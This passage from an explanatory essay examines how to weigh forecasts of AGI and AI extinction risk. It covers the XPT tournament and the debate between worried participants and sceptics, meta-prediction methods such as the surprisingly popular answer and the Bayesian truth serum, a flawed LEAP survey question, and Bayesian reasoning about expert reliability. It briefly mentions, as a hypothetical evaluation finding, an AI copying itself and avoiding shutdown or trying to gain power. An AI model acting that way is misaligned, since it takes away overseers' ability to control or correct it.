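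Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns does much worse, because he applied it to the evolution of life and the whole history of technology. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed evolution by millions or even billions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a second and deadlier Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Any of these events would have completely changed Kurzweil's timeline. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the broad law is almost certainly wrong and is best read as a literary device. When they restrict it to computing, it holds up about as well as Moore's law.

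The check depends on our judgement of what could have happened, and it can't be used to predict when a trend will end. A trend that would have continued under many different histories may still reach a physical limit. Passing the check also isn't evidence that faster computers will lead to superintelligence. The growth in computing power used to train AI, which has been four- to fivefold a year since 2010, seems less resilient than Moore's law, because it would have slowed if a few companies and their investors had decided to spend less.

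### Does short-range accuracy show whom to trust?

We might instead trust the long-range forecasts of the people who are most accurate over the short range. The XPT's organisers wanted to find out whether short-range accuracy is related to beliefs about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

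This result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasts. There were few questions, and the groups' accuracy differed very little, so there was little difference in skill to detect. Even a strong correlation would only have shown what the best short-range forecasters believed about 2100, and they could still have been wrong.

The median AI expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, as a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

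Months of debate barely changed this, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format, saying they had argued in comment threads, waited days for replies and hardly got to know their teammates. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a representative sample, as about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists often worry about extinction, so other experts might have given lower figures.

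The wording of a question can also change the estimates people give. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute thought the experts and superforecasters would be less affected, since the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody had tested it on either group.

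### An attempt to find the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Institute held a smaller, more intensive debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

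By the end of the debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The worried group's small drop was partly unrelated to the debate. Of the six who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out.

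The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that we should partly expect such a small change, because if one question could resolve most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably have disagreed less to begin with.

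The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best questions were mostly about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anyone had developed new lethal technologies or seen an AI try to gain power. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects mattered surprisingly little to either group. So although the superforecasters were less accurate on the tests in the previous section, that record may do little to settle the argument about extinction.

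Both groups expected very capable AI this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years.

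Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or would leave a long tail of tasks to people. Those doubts concern the fourth link of the singularity claim. But the groups also started from different expectations. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group noted that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics also gave little weight to many-step theoretical arguments, so better evidence on one step might not persuade them.

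### Should governments use these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor think these estimates are too unreliable for governments to use. They argue that a government that restricts what people can do should be able to explain why to the people it burdens. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar cases, a tested theory or a good record on similar questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI extinction have none of these. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it.

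They object to basing costly policies on numbers that forecasters can't justify. They largely agree in principle with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, which defends giving probabilities to events that happen only once. They also see a use for forecasts of measurable AI milestones.

One reply is that governments can't avoid such judgements by refusing to state them. A government that leaves AI development alone is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept, or as if intervening would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make such a judgement when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One of their readers objected that if the probabilities are so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about that either.

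Stating a probability doesn't make it reliable, but a government can sometimes decide without a precise one by asking how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. If that threshold is 0.1%, both XPT medians exceed it, so the dispute between experts and superforecasters doesn't affect the decision. If it is 1%, the medians fall on either side of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger. The method fails if someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, because then any risk, however small, would justify almost any policy.

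The government also needs to know how much the policy would reduce the risk, which a single probability of extinction doesn't show. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how the outcome would change under different policies. They also advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and agree beforehand on what evidence would make them change their plans. One trigger they suggest is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. That would be strong evidence for the first link, and a government could respond to it without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. At present, though, the government would have to rely largely on AI companies to find out whether this level of automation had been reached.

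## What can be learned from asking people to predict other people's opinions?

Researchers can score a prediction of other people's opinions (a meta-prediction) as soon as those people have given their own answers. They have used meta-predictions to find the right answer when the majority is wrong, to encourage honesty, and to reward careful forecasting on questions whose answers nobody can check.

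### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority vote fails when only a minority knows the relevant fact. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is a large and famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to get the right answer without knowing who the informed people are:

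1. Each person answers the question.
2. Each person also predicts what percentage of people will give each answer.
3. The researchers average the predictions and compare them with the votes. The winner is the answer that got more votes than people predicted, even if it lost the vote.

In a group of MIT students, only about a third correctly answered "no", according to RetailWire, but the group had predicted that just 23% would. "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because it got more votes than predicted.

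Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two worlds. In one, Philadelphia isn't the capital and 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital and 90% say so. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. If the real vote is 60%, "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no", the right answer, gets more. In other yes-or-no questions too, the right answer gets more votes in the world where it is right than in the world where it is wrong, so anyone who allows for both worlds will predict too few votes for it.

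Asking people how sure they are can't replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with a more detailed model, which compares Philadelphia with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. (It is.)

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
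| People who would vote "yes" if the truth were the opposite | 95% | 17% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence, and differ only in people's predictions of how others would vote. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must therefore give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong.

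Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split, so the method could rarely overturn the majority.

The art questions show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting its price above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge again for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this repeated counting, in effect lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

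The mathematical proof assumes a very large group of people who reason correctly from their evidence and know how others would vote in each possible world. Real people may have no idea how others would vote. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurelien Baillon notes that if everyone guesses an even split, the method gives the same answer as a majority vote.

A worse failure is possible when the minority is wrong. Suppose 10 people in 100 believe a fringe theory that the other 90 have barely heard of. If the believers predict 10% support and everyone else predicts 2%, the average prediction is 2.8%. Actual support is 10%, so the theory counts as surprisingly popular whether or not there is any evidence for it. This can't happen in the model, because ideal respondents would know how many people believe the theory when it is false.

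That makes the method risky for AGI forecasts. A small group that expects AGI by 2028 may know something other people don't, or its members may have persuaded one another. In either case, outsiders could easily underestimate the group's size. The method also can't select the correct answer if nobody in the survey believes it. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits people's evidence may be wrong when that evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence", which is a more modest question than what will happen.

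### Paying people to be honest

All this takes people's answers at face value, but some respondents have reasons to misreport. A researcher at an AI company might prefer to give a forecast that suits the company. Someone could also help a favourite answer win by predicting an absurdly low vote for it. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, is a scoring rule that makes honesty the best strategy. One part of a person's score depends on how accurately they predict the votes. The other depends on their own answer:

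score for an answer = log(actual share of votes ÷ predicted share of votes)

With the MIT figures and natural logarithms, the students who answered "no" would get log(0.33 ÷ 0.23) = 0.36. Those who answered "yes" would get log(0.67 ÷ 0.77) = −0.14.

People have to answer before they see the votes, so they can't pick the answer with the higher score. They have to guess which answer will be more common than people predicted, and their own opinion is a good clue. In the Philadelphia model, someone who votes "no" expects 29% of people to vote "no", while someone who votes "yes" expects only 14% to. Each side thinks its own answer is more common than the other side thinks it is, so each expects to score best by telling the truth.

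The argument assumes that other people also answer honestly, and that people disagree because they have seen different evidence. The truth serum also rewards sincere beliefs whether or not they are true. If everyone expects AGI in 2045 and predicts that everyone else will say so, the actual and predicted shares are both 100% and the logarithm of their ratio is zero, so nobody loses any points even if AGI arrives in 2030. The truth serum might help us find out what AI company staff really expect, but we would still have to judge whether they are right.

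### Predicting another panel's median

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check in time. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the other group's median is 1%. With squared error, where lower is better, an answer of 2% scores 0.0001 and an answer of 10% scores 0.0081.

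The forecasters don't know the other group's median when they answer. If they think the other group is skilled and working hard, a good way to predict its conclusion is to study the question carefully themselves. This assumes that the truth is the most obvious target for both groups, but for AI there are easier ones. Someone asked to predict a panel's date for AGI could copy the panel's last published date, such as LEAP's 2050, without thinking about AI.

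Reciprocal scoring also penalises anyone who is right when the other group is wrong. Superforecasters in the XPT gave AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad only a 2.3% chance. If one forecaster had said 60% and another 3%, scoring them against the superforecasters' figure would have given the first 0.33 and the second almost zero, where lower is better. Scoring them against what happened would have given the first 0.16 and the second 0.94.

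The XPT paid bonuses to participants who predicted other people's forecasts well and wrote persuasive explanations of their own. The organisers wanted to test whether these skills are an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk.

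People who gave low estimates of extinction risk may have predicted others' opinions better because the median estimates were also low, and people often assume that others think as they do. Suppose the true median is 2% and everyone guesses halfway between that and their own estimate. Someone who believes the risk is 1% will guess 1.5%, and someone who believes it is 30% will guess 16%. The second person is much worse at predicting opinions, but could still be right about extinction.

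Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so finding the same pattern for every source of risk adds little evidence.

### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

Even the people who run a survey can mistake a prediction of other people's opinions for a prediction of events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, released by the Forecasting Research Institute in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days, weeks or months.

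The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI progress when the Institute polls them in December 2030. It didn't ask how likely rapid progress was.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) used two comparisons to explain why the predicted share of people who will give an answer isn't a probability. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted by then. Almost all of them will say yes if it has, and almost none if it hasn't, so a person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

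The blogger titotal then showed with numbers how far the answers can diverge. Take someone who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They think that if it happens, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. If it doesn't happen, they think there is still a 20% chance of that verdict. Their probability of a "rapid" verdict is:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

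Someone who thinks rapid AI progress has a 23% chance of happening can therefore give a 36% chance that the panel will say it happened. The second number would be higher than the first even if the panel didn't lean towards "rapid". If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, the prediction would still be 28%, because someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely expects the panel to be more likely to declare it wrongly than to miss it.

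The survey asked for a share of panelists, though, which requires a different calculation. titotal imagines a panel of 57 people (the real one had 339 experts). The same person expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. The average number is:

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 11.27 + 10.01 = 21.28

That is about 37% of the panel. titotal's post gives 20 panelists, or 35%, which would follow if the second number were 11 instead of 13.

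The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP uses squared error, which a forecaster minimises by giving the average. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median. This person thinks progress probably won't be rapid, so their median is 13 panelists, or 23% (titotal gives 11, or 20%). The median matches their belief about AI only by coincidence.

We can also work backwards from the published 23% to respondents' beliefs about AI. If they answered the question as written, the beliefs we infer depend on what they expected from the panel.

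| Panelists who choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panelists who choose it if progress is not rapid | Belief in rapid progress that gives an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | Under 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The first row assumes a unanimous panel that is never wrong, and it matches the original report. In the third row, which uses titotal's own numbers, someone who thought rapid progress almost impossible would give the same answer.

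We don't know which row is closest, or how many respondents answered the question as written. The question was three and a half pages long, including its descriptions of the scenarios, and David Mathers, who took part as a forecaster, later admitted that he had misread it. Some respondents may simply have given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report described their answers correctly by accident.

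Bouchard also objected to the scenarios because even "slow" progress included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and there was no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. But the options offered can influence which answer seems normal. The Institute would have to test a version with a lower option to find out whether that happened here.

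By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The Institute still defended asking the question this way. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the panel's votes will be recorded, so the Institute can score the forecasts against them. Karger, who helped write the report, added that the question separates a person's own view from the panel's, so a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. He also said that the report had five main findings, each based on several pieces of evidence, so an error in one question had little effect on them.

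titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the report, but considered the question important because only a handful of the 18 asked about AI progress in general. Karger's stubborn panelist doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Someone who gives a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think the panel will vote at random. titotal suggests asking panelists three things: their own probability of rapid progress, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share who will choose it if progress really is rapid. This would take longer to answer, but readers would get the experts' beliefs about AI, and the Institute would still have something to score.

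### What researchers think their colleagues think

LEAP's members won't find out until 2030 how well they predicted their panel. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on getting computers to handle human language, have already taken a similar test. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers whether they agreed with each statement on a list and what percentage of their field would agree. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

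| Statement | Average prediction | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| Anonymous review is worth restricting the spread of papers under review | 51% | 63% |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 47% | 36% |
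| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

The error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models had given a false impression of what the field believed. When asked what would contribute most to progress over the next ten years, respondents also expected hardware and data to be the most popular answer, but more people chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks.

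The average predictions in the table are all between 47% and 51%, although actual agreement ranged from 17% to 67%. An average near 50% can mean that people expect an even split, or that they don't know and their guesses cancel out. Individual predictions of opinion on scaling varied a lot, so many people were probably guessing.

This weakens one of the survey's more reassuring results, Michael and colleagues' conclusion that the field knows AGI is controversial. Among respondents, 58% agreed that AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers and 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards it, and respondents' predictions of these percentages were also near the middle. But people who had no idea what their colleagues thought, and so guessed near 50%, would have seemed just as well informed.

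Individual predictions were poor. Respondents who called themselves "slightly confident" did best, with an average error of 18.5 percentage points. The "completely confident" did worst, at 20.9 points, though they made up only 5% of the sample. On the 17 questions about the state of the field, scaling, AGI and language understanding, someone who always answered 50% would have had an average error of 14.5 points. The comparison isn't exact, because the respondents' errors also include later questions, some of which had larger majorities. Even so, respondents don't seem to have learned much about their colleagues' beliefs from working in the field.

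The survey's figures for actual agreement are uncertain too. Respondents were predicting the views of about 6,300 researchers, and only about 5% of those took part. Americans and academics were heavily represented, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Who took part matters for some questions, since 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. But it would take a very large bias to explain the gap between 17% and 47% on scaling.

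One statement will also test the surprisingly popular method. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought that at least one of the five most-cited NLP systems in 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. They had predicted less than 50% agreement, so "yes" is both the majority answer and the surprisingly popular one. Michael and colleagues were sceptical because the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to meet that standard. If they are right, both the majority vote and the surprisingly popular method will have given the wrong answer.

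Michael and colleagues based their survey on David Bourget and David Chalmers's survey of philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that a field's received wisdom often reflects what most people think most people think. An AI researcher who says that "most experts think" AGI is near may be repeating such a belief. If these beliefs are typically wrong by about 20 percentage points, a supposed majority of 60% could easily be a minority of 40%. The claim needs survey evidence, and the survey's wording matters. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 73% agreed that AI could "plausibly" change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but respondents weren't asked whether they expected it to.

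## How much should expert opinion count, and what should opinions about experts change?

Even when a survey accurately reports what most experts think, readers still have to decide how far to change their own beliefs, and that depends on how reliable the experts are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how to include a judgement of their reliability without counting it twice.

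### How reliability enters the calculation

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that AGI will arrive by 2040, and then hears an expert say that it will. The reader thinks this expert says "yes" to such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. Bayes' rule divides the chance of a correct "yes" by the chance of any "yes":

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 ÷ 0.32 = 50%

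A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The expert is four times as likely to say "yes" if the claim is true as if it is false, so a "yes" raises the odds to 4 to 4, which is 50%.

Nobody knows how accurate experts are about AGI, because none has a track record of predicting when it will arrive. Suppose the reader thinks there is only a 50% chance that the expert is informative, meaning right 80% of the time, and that otherwise the expert's answer is a coin toss. The expert then has a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% chance of saying "yes" if the claim is true, and a 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 35% chance if it is false. A "yes" raises the reader's belief from 20% to only 0.13 ÷ 0.41, or about 32%.

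| Chance that the expert is informative | Belief after a "yes" | Belief after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 32% | 12% |
| 90% | 46% | 7% |
| 100% | 50% | 6% |

A higher opinion of the expert makes either answer count for more, but it doesn't favour "yes" or "no". People can easily mistake it for an extra vote. For example, someone might hear the "yes" and move to 50%, then learn that other researchers admire the expert and move to 60%. But 50% is already the right figure for an expert who is certainly informative, so praise could justify a higher one only by showing that the expert is right more than 80% of the time.

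The answer should also change the reader's opinion of the expert. Someone who thinks the claim is unlikely expects an informative expert to say "no" 68% of the time, so a "yes" lowers the chance that the expert is informative, rather than tossing a coin, from 50% to 39%. The 32% in the table already includes this effect, so the reader shouldn't discount the answer again for being surprising.

### Second-hand reports

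Now suppose a newspaper reports the interview. Readers who missed it learn what the expert said, but those who heard it learn nothing new about AGI, because the newspaper would have printed the same report whether or not the expert was right. If someone who heard the interview mistakes the report for a second expert's opinion, their belief rises from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 80% (4 to 1).

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) shows in *Experts* that once we know one person's opinion, a second person's agreement is further evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman calls someone who fails this test a "non-discriminating reflector". Even someone who repeats only 40% of a guru's opinions adds nothing if they repeat the true and the false ones equally often.

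Agreement adds evidence if the second person reached the opinion independently or checked it critically. Suppose an AI researcher reads a colleague's forecast and looks for flaws the colleague missed. If the researcher would endorse 90% of correct forecasts and 45% of wrong ones, an endorsement doubles the odds that the forecast is correct, raising its probability from 50% to 67%.

### Why a thousand experts are not a thousand pieces of evidence

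Most experts do some thinking of their own but share some errors with their colleagues. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If every expert's errors also have the same variance (a measure of their typical size), then n forecasts are worth this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each forecast's error has variance v, the error variance is v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n for the average of n correlated forecasts and v ÷ m for the average of m independent ones. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

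| Correlation r | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors (r) were 0.3, an illustrative value, a thousand experts would provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and the first ten would provide most of that. If each expert's date is typically wrong by 15 years, averaging a thousand independent dates would reduce the error to about six months. With an r of 0.3, the error would still be about eight years.

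Nobody can measure r for AGI dates, because we won't know the errors until AGI arrives. Wide disagreement in a survey doesn't show that r is low, because the spread reflects only the part of the errors that respondents don't share. Their forecasts could scatter widely around a date that is 30 years wrong.

AI forecasters probably share errors, for several reasons. They look at the same few tests and charts, so if METR's tasks exaggerate real progress, everyone who extends METR's trend will make the same mistake. New products also change many minds at once, as the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably did in the AI Impacts surveys. And many forecasters know one another. Karnofsky agrees with critics that the discussion of transformative AI is small, homogeneous and insular.

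Forecasters may also share assumptions that have little to do with computer science. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace many of today's arguments to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge gave three reasons to expect machines to surpass humanity: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will improve themselves, and people will compete to build them first. Fisher and Severini think later writers largely kept this pattern, even those who disagree about when AGI will come and whether it will be good. The assumption that technology keeps accelerating is much older than AI. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would look like a straight line to infinity by 2025.

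Fisher and Severini describe the sceptics as a more eclectic group, united mainly by disbelief. If their reasons really are more varied, each sceptic's opinion may add more evidence for their shared view. But they could also share an error, such as assuming that the future will be much like the past.

Forecasts also become correlated when forecasters defer to each other. In an example from Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks who has written in defence of deference, Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each think it is 40% likely, so the average is 53%. But if Beatrice hears Adam's view first and reports 60% as a compromise, the average rises to 60%, because Adam's opinion has been partly counted twice. Lewis recommends that people publish the estimate they reached themselves and use the compromise for their own decisions. AI surveys rarely ask respondents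 which of the two they are giving.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we treat experts as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. He also thinks a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. In the table, ten forecasters with an r of 0.1 are worth more than a thousand with an r of 0.3. Someone who already has a large survey of AI researchers would probably learn more from a few capable people with different training and sources than from another thousand AI researchers.

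### Five ways to choose between experts

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that a layperson choosing between rival experts has little hope of settling the question personally, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman therefore looks for five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records.

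Experts' arguments are of limited help to laypeople, who often can't check them. Goldman calls statements that a layperson can check "exoteric" and those that only an expert can check "esoteric." The economists' condition for self-sustaining AI progress contains both. Anyone can confirm that 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15, but few people can tell whether researchers have measured the 6.5 correctly. AI researchers in surveys mostly give numbers without arguments. Company leaders and superforecasters publish their reasoning, but much of it depends on claims that a layperson can't check.

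Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly can't, the first probably knows more. But he warns that quick, smooth answers can come from practice at speaking. This is a particular problem with laboratory leaders, who regularly have to persuade investors and journalists. The 2023 debate between AI sceptics and people worried about AI had no winner obvious to a layperson.

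Agreement between the four groups is stronger evidence than agreement within any one of them, because different groups' errors probably have different sources. AI researchers share training and data, laboratory leaders share commercial pressures, and economists share models. Superforecasters often work in teams and read one another's reasoning. So far, the groups agree that AI will become very capable this century far more than they agree on when.

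Credentials are useful only if they certify the right skill. An AI researcher's publications show an ability to build or study AI systems. Karnofsky compares asking AI researchers when transformative AI will arrive to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Both groups know part of the answer, but forecasting is a different activity. He lists questions that a forecast may depend on, including how AI systems compare with animal brains, how training costs will change, and how economies grew in the past, and no degree covers all of them. Economists have relevant training on past growth and on what happens after transformative AI arrives, but less on when engineers will build it. Leading an AI laboratory shows success at running a company, sometimes combined with an outstanding research career. Superforecasters, unusually, earn their title through accurate predictions, though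 on questions that close much sooner than those about transformative AI.

### Interests and self-selection

Goldman uses a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs to illustrate how interests can affect experts' conclusions. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias could explain the difference, but the companies might also have chosen to sponsor studies of their most promising drugs. Staff at AI companies may likewise predict early dates for transformative AI because they benefit from such predictions, or because people who already expect it soon are more likely to apply to work there.

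The pressures on each group don't all push towards early dates. Most of the entries below are plausible guesses, since hardly anyone has measured these effects.

| Group | Possible bias towards earlier dates | Possible bias towards later dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Excitement attracts funding, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field | Past failures make bold dates embarrassing, and optimists may leave universities for companies that surveys cover poorly |
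| Laboratory leaders | Investors and recruits like to hear that AGI is close, and doubters rarely start AGI companies | Talk of an early date may bring regulation |
| Economists | Those who choose to study transformative AI probably take it seriously | Most of their data come from periods of gradual growth, and colleagues may think less of them for dramatic forecasts |
| Superforecasters | Those interested in AI may be more likely to join studies of it | They proved themselves on questions where expecting little change is often right |

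People on both sides also accuse their opponents of bad motives. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks some chief executives warn about AI because regulation would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI, so he has an interest in less regulation. The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres attribute much of the optimism about AI to political ideology. Geoffrey Hinton attributes his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". These disputes are mostly about whether AI will be dangerous, but the same influences could affect the dates people predict.

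If experts have an interest in a prediction, listeners should adjust their beliefs less in response to it, but they shouldn't conclude that it's false. Suppose the leader of an AI laboratory would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if it were coming by then and 60% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought it 20% likely should raise that estimate to 27% after hearing the prediction. If the same leader said AGI was further away, the listener should lower the estimate to about 6%. A statement against the speaker's interest is much stronger evidence, so an AI company head who gives a late date, or a well-known sceptic who moves to an early one, deserves more attention than either would for repeating their usual position.

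### Track records, again

Goldman considers past success perhaps the best evidence a layperson can get, because laypeople can sometimes check claims that only experts could assess when they were made. In 2000, only an astronomer could have known whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore confirm that someone was repeatedly right without understanding how they did it. Goldman adds that people with proven records can lend credibility to those they train or recommend.

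None of the four groups has such a record for AGI, so a layperson has to use their records on smaller questions. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and laboratory leaders have often predicted practical use too early. Economists as a group have hardly any public record of forecasting AI. A layperson might therefore trust different groups on different parts of the question, for example AI researchers on next year's systems and economists on how far those systems could raise output.

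The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that when the evidence is uncertain, experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases. But experts can share these biases and still be more accurate, because they have knowledge that novices lack. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public did much worse than the experts. Mizrahi's argument is more convincing for predictions of dates decades away, where knowledge of today's systems may be of little use.

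### Should we meet our opponents in the middle?

Suppose an argument convinces a layperson that there is a 70% chance of superintelligence by 2039. She then learns that the median answers of LEAP's experts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then, and superintelligence is unlikely to come before AGI. Philosophers disagree about how much she should change her mind.

Much of the philosophical debate concerns "epistemic peers", people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic and work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely, which philosophers call "conciliation".

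Adam Elga argues more generally that when you disagree with someone, you should trust your own answer only as much as you would have expected to before you worked on the question. If you favoured your answer just because it was yours, a long series of disagreements would convince you that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the answers.

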